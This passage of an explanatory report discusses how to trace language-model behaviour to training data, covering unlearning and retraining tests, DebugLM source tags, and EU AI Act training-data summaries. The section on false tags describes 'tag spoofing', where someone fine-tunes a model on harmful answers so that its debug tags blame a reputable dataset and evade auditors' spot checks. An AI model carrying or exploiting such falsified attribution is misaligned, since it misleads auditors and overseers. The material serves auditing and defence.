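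| Benchmark | Additional accuracy lost with influential documents (median) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 points | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The random documents from the same topic are a good control, because they show that the loss on SocialIQA isn't just due to forgetting a topic. But the method clearly passed on only one of four benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the supposedly influential ones. The revised paper reports that the selective damage also occurred in two other open models, although the map of influential categories differed for each corpus.

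Even the success on SocialIQA is weaker evidence than it looks that the model learned the ability from the selected documents. Attribution selects documents whose gradients resemble the benchmark's, and unlearning pushes the weights against those gradients, so we should expect the benchmark score to drop somewhat even if the model learned the ability elsewhere. Unlearning also does general damage to a model. In a larger version of the test, which unlearned 2,000 documents at a time, unlearning documents from random topics did about as much damage as unlearning documents from a single topic did for many of the topics.

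### Removing the data and training again

The most direct evidence comes from a removal test like the one that Sindlinger and colleagues ran on Wikipedia facts, which compares a model with a second one trained without the suspected data. The effect of a set of documents S on some behaviour is then

effect of S = B(D) − B(D without S),

where B(D) measures the behaviour of a model trained on the data D. If everything else stays the same, apart from chance differences between runs, the missing data must be responsible for the change. A tag or an influence score only predicts this result. Polite match reports might score highly, but the insults would survive their removal.

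Researchers therefore use retraining to judge attribution methods. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes two such tests on GPT-2, a small older model. One uses 100 models, each trained on a random half of the data, and checks whether the influence scores of the included examples predict each model's loss. The other removes the 50 to 300 highest-ranked examples, fine-tunes the model again, and compares the drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number at random.

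Removing a page also changes nothing if another page states the same fact and either would have been enough. Zhou and colleagues note the same limit in their test of prompts, which counts information that only reinforces an answer as having no influence. An auditor should therefore remove together all the texts that state a claim, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. Retraining takes a lot of computing time. The checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

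Checking an attribution by retraining takes much less compute when the behaviour comes from a late stage of training, because only that stage has to run again. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a harmful behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each attribution method, Goodfire took the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, removed them or swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and repeated only this stage. It then measured how often the new model gave harmful responses to 120 held-out prompts.

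Researchers could test DebugLM the same way, since its tags cover only fine-tuning, but Mo and colleagues report no such test. It would require fine-tuning five more models, each without one of the five datasets, and recording which answers change. If the tags correctly identify causes, answers tagged ChatDoctor should change mainly in the model trained without ChatDoctor. WMDP answers that Qwen could already give before fine-tuning should remain the same in the model trained without WMDP, which would show that their tags are wrong.

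### False tags and too many sources

Whoever trains a model last can change what its tags mean. Someone could fine-tune DebugLM on harmful answers and use the debug form to give them a reputable dataset's tag. An auditor who later asks for the source would blame the wrong dataset. Mo and colleagues call this "tag spoofing" and recommend using the tags only alongside other safeguards. Ordinary use wouldn't reveal the change, because the tags appear only after the debug token.

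A model can also give false tags without anyone intending it to. If a company fine-tunes the model on its own untagged documents, the model has no tag for those documents and may give one of the old tags instead. The five tags in the main experiment don't include one for "none of these". A developer could keep the original weights and compare the original and current models' tags on a fixed set of questions. A difference would show that something had changed, but matching tags would prove little, since a careful attacker would avoid changing those answers.

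The number of sources is a separate problem. DebugLM's largest test used 199 author tags, but a pretraining corpus draws on millions of websites. Llama-3-8B stores 4,096 numbers for each token it can read and another 4,096 for each token it can write, so a million single-token tags would add about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly doubling the size of the model. Building tags from several ordinary tokens would avoid this, but then a developer could no longer read the probability of every source in one step. Many websites also supply too few pages for a model to learn what distinguishes them. Mo and colleagues say it remains open whether the method can handle millions of overlapping sources.

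### What European law requires

An auditor who wants to remove data or check a tag first has to know what the training data were. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose some of this. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The provider must also keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. *Annex XI* (2024) requires this documentation to cover the "type and provenance of data" and how the provider cleaned and filtered them. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the models pose systemic risks, but they must still publish the summary.

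The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain:

| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Websites the provider crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
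| Users' data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Text written by other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |

Smaller companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. No provider has to list individual works or the exact proportions of its sources. Providers only have to report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. The Commission says one reason for these limits is to protect trade secrets.

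The list of domains could be quite informative. In the DCLM corpus, the largest 2% of sites hold 65% of the text, so a list of the top 10% would cover even more, though it would omit 90% of sites. But the list is required only for pages that the provider crawled itself or had crawled on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that took its web pages from there can name it, link to it and describe in general terms how it selected the pages. That leaves an auditor with much the same gap that *What Carries Forward?* describes. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used a domain missing from the list, but this is voluntary.

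Fine-tuning adds another gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its provider has to describe only the data it added and name the original model. An auditor then has to combine two summaries, and the original model's summary may not exist yet, because providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish one.

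The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office checks whether a summary is complete, but it won't check whether a provider used a particular work. The rules on the summary also don't require providers to be able to trace an answer to its training data, with tags or otherwise.
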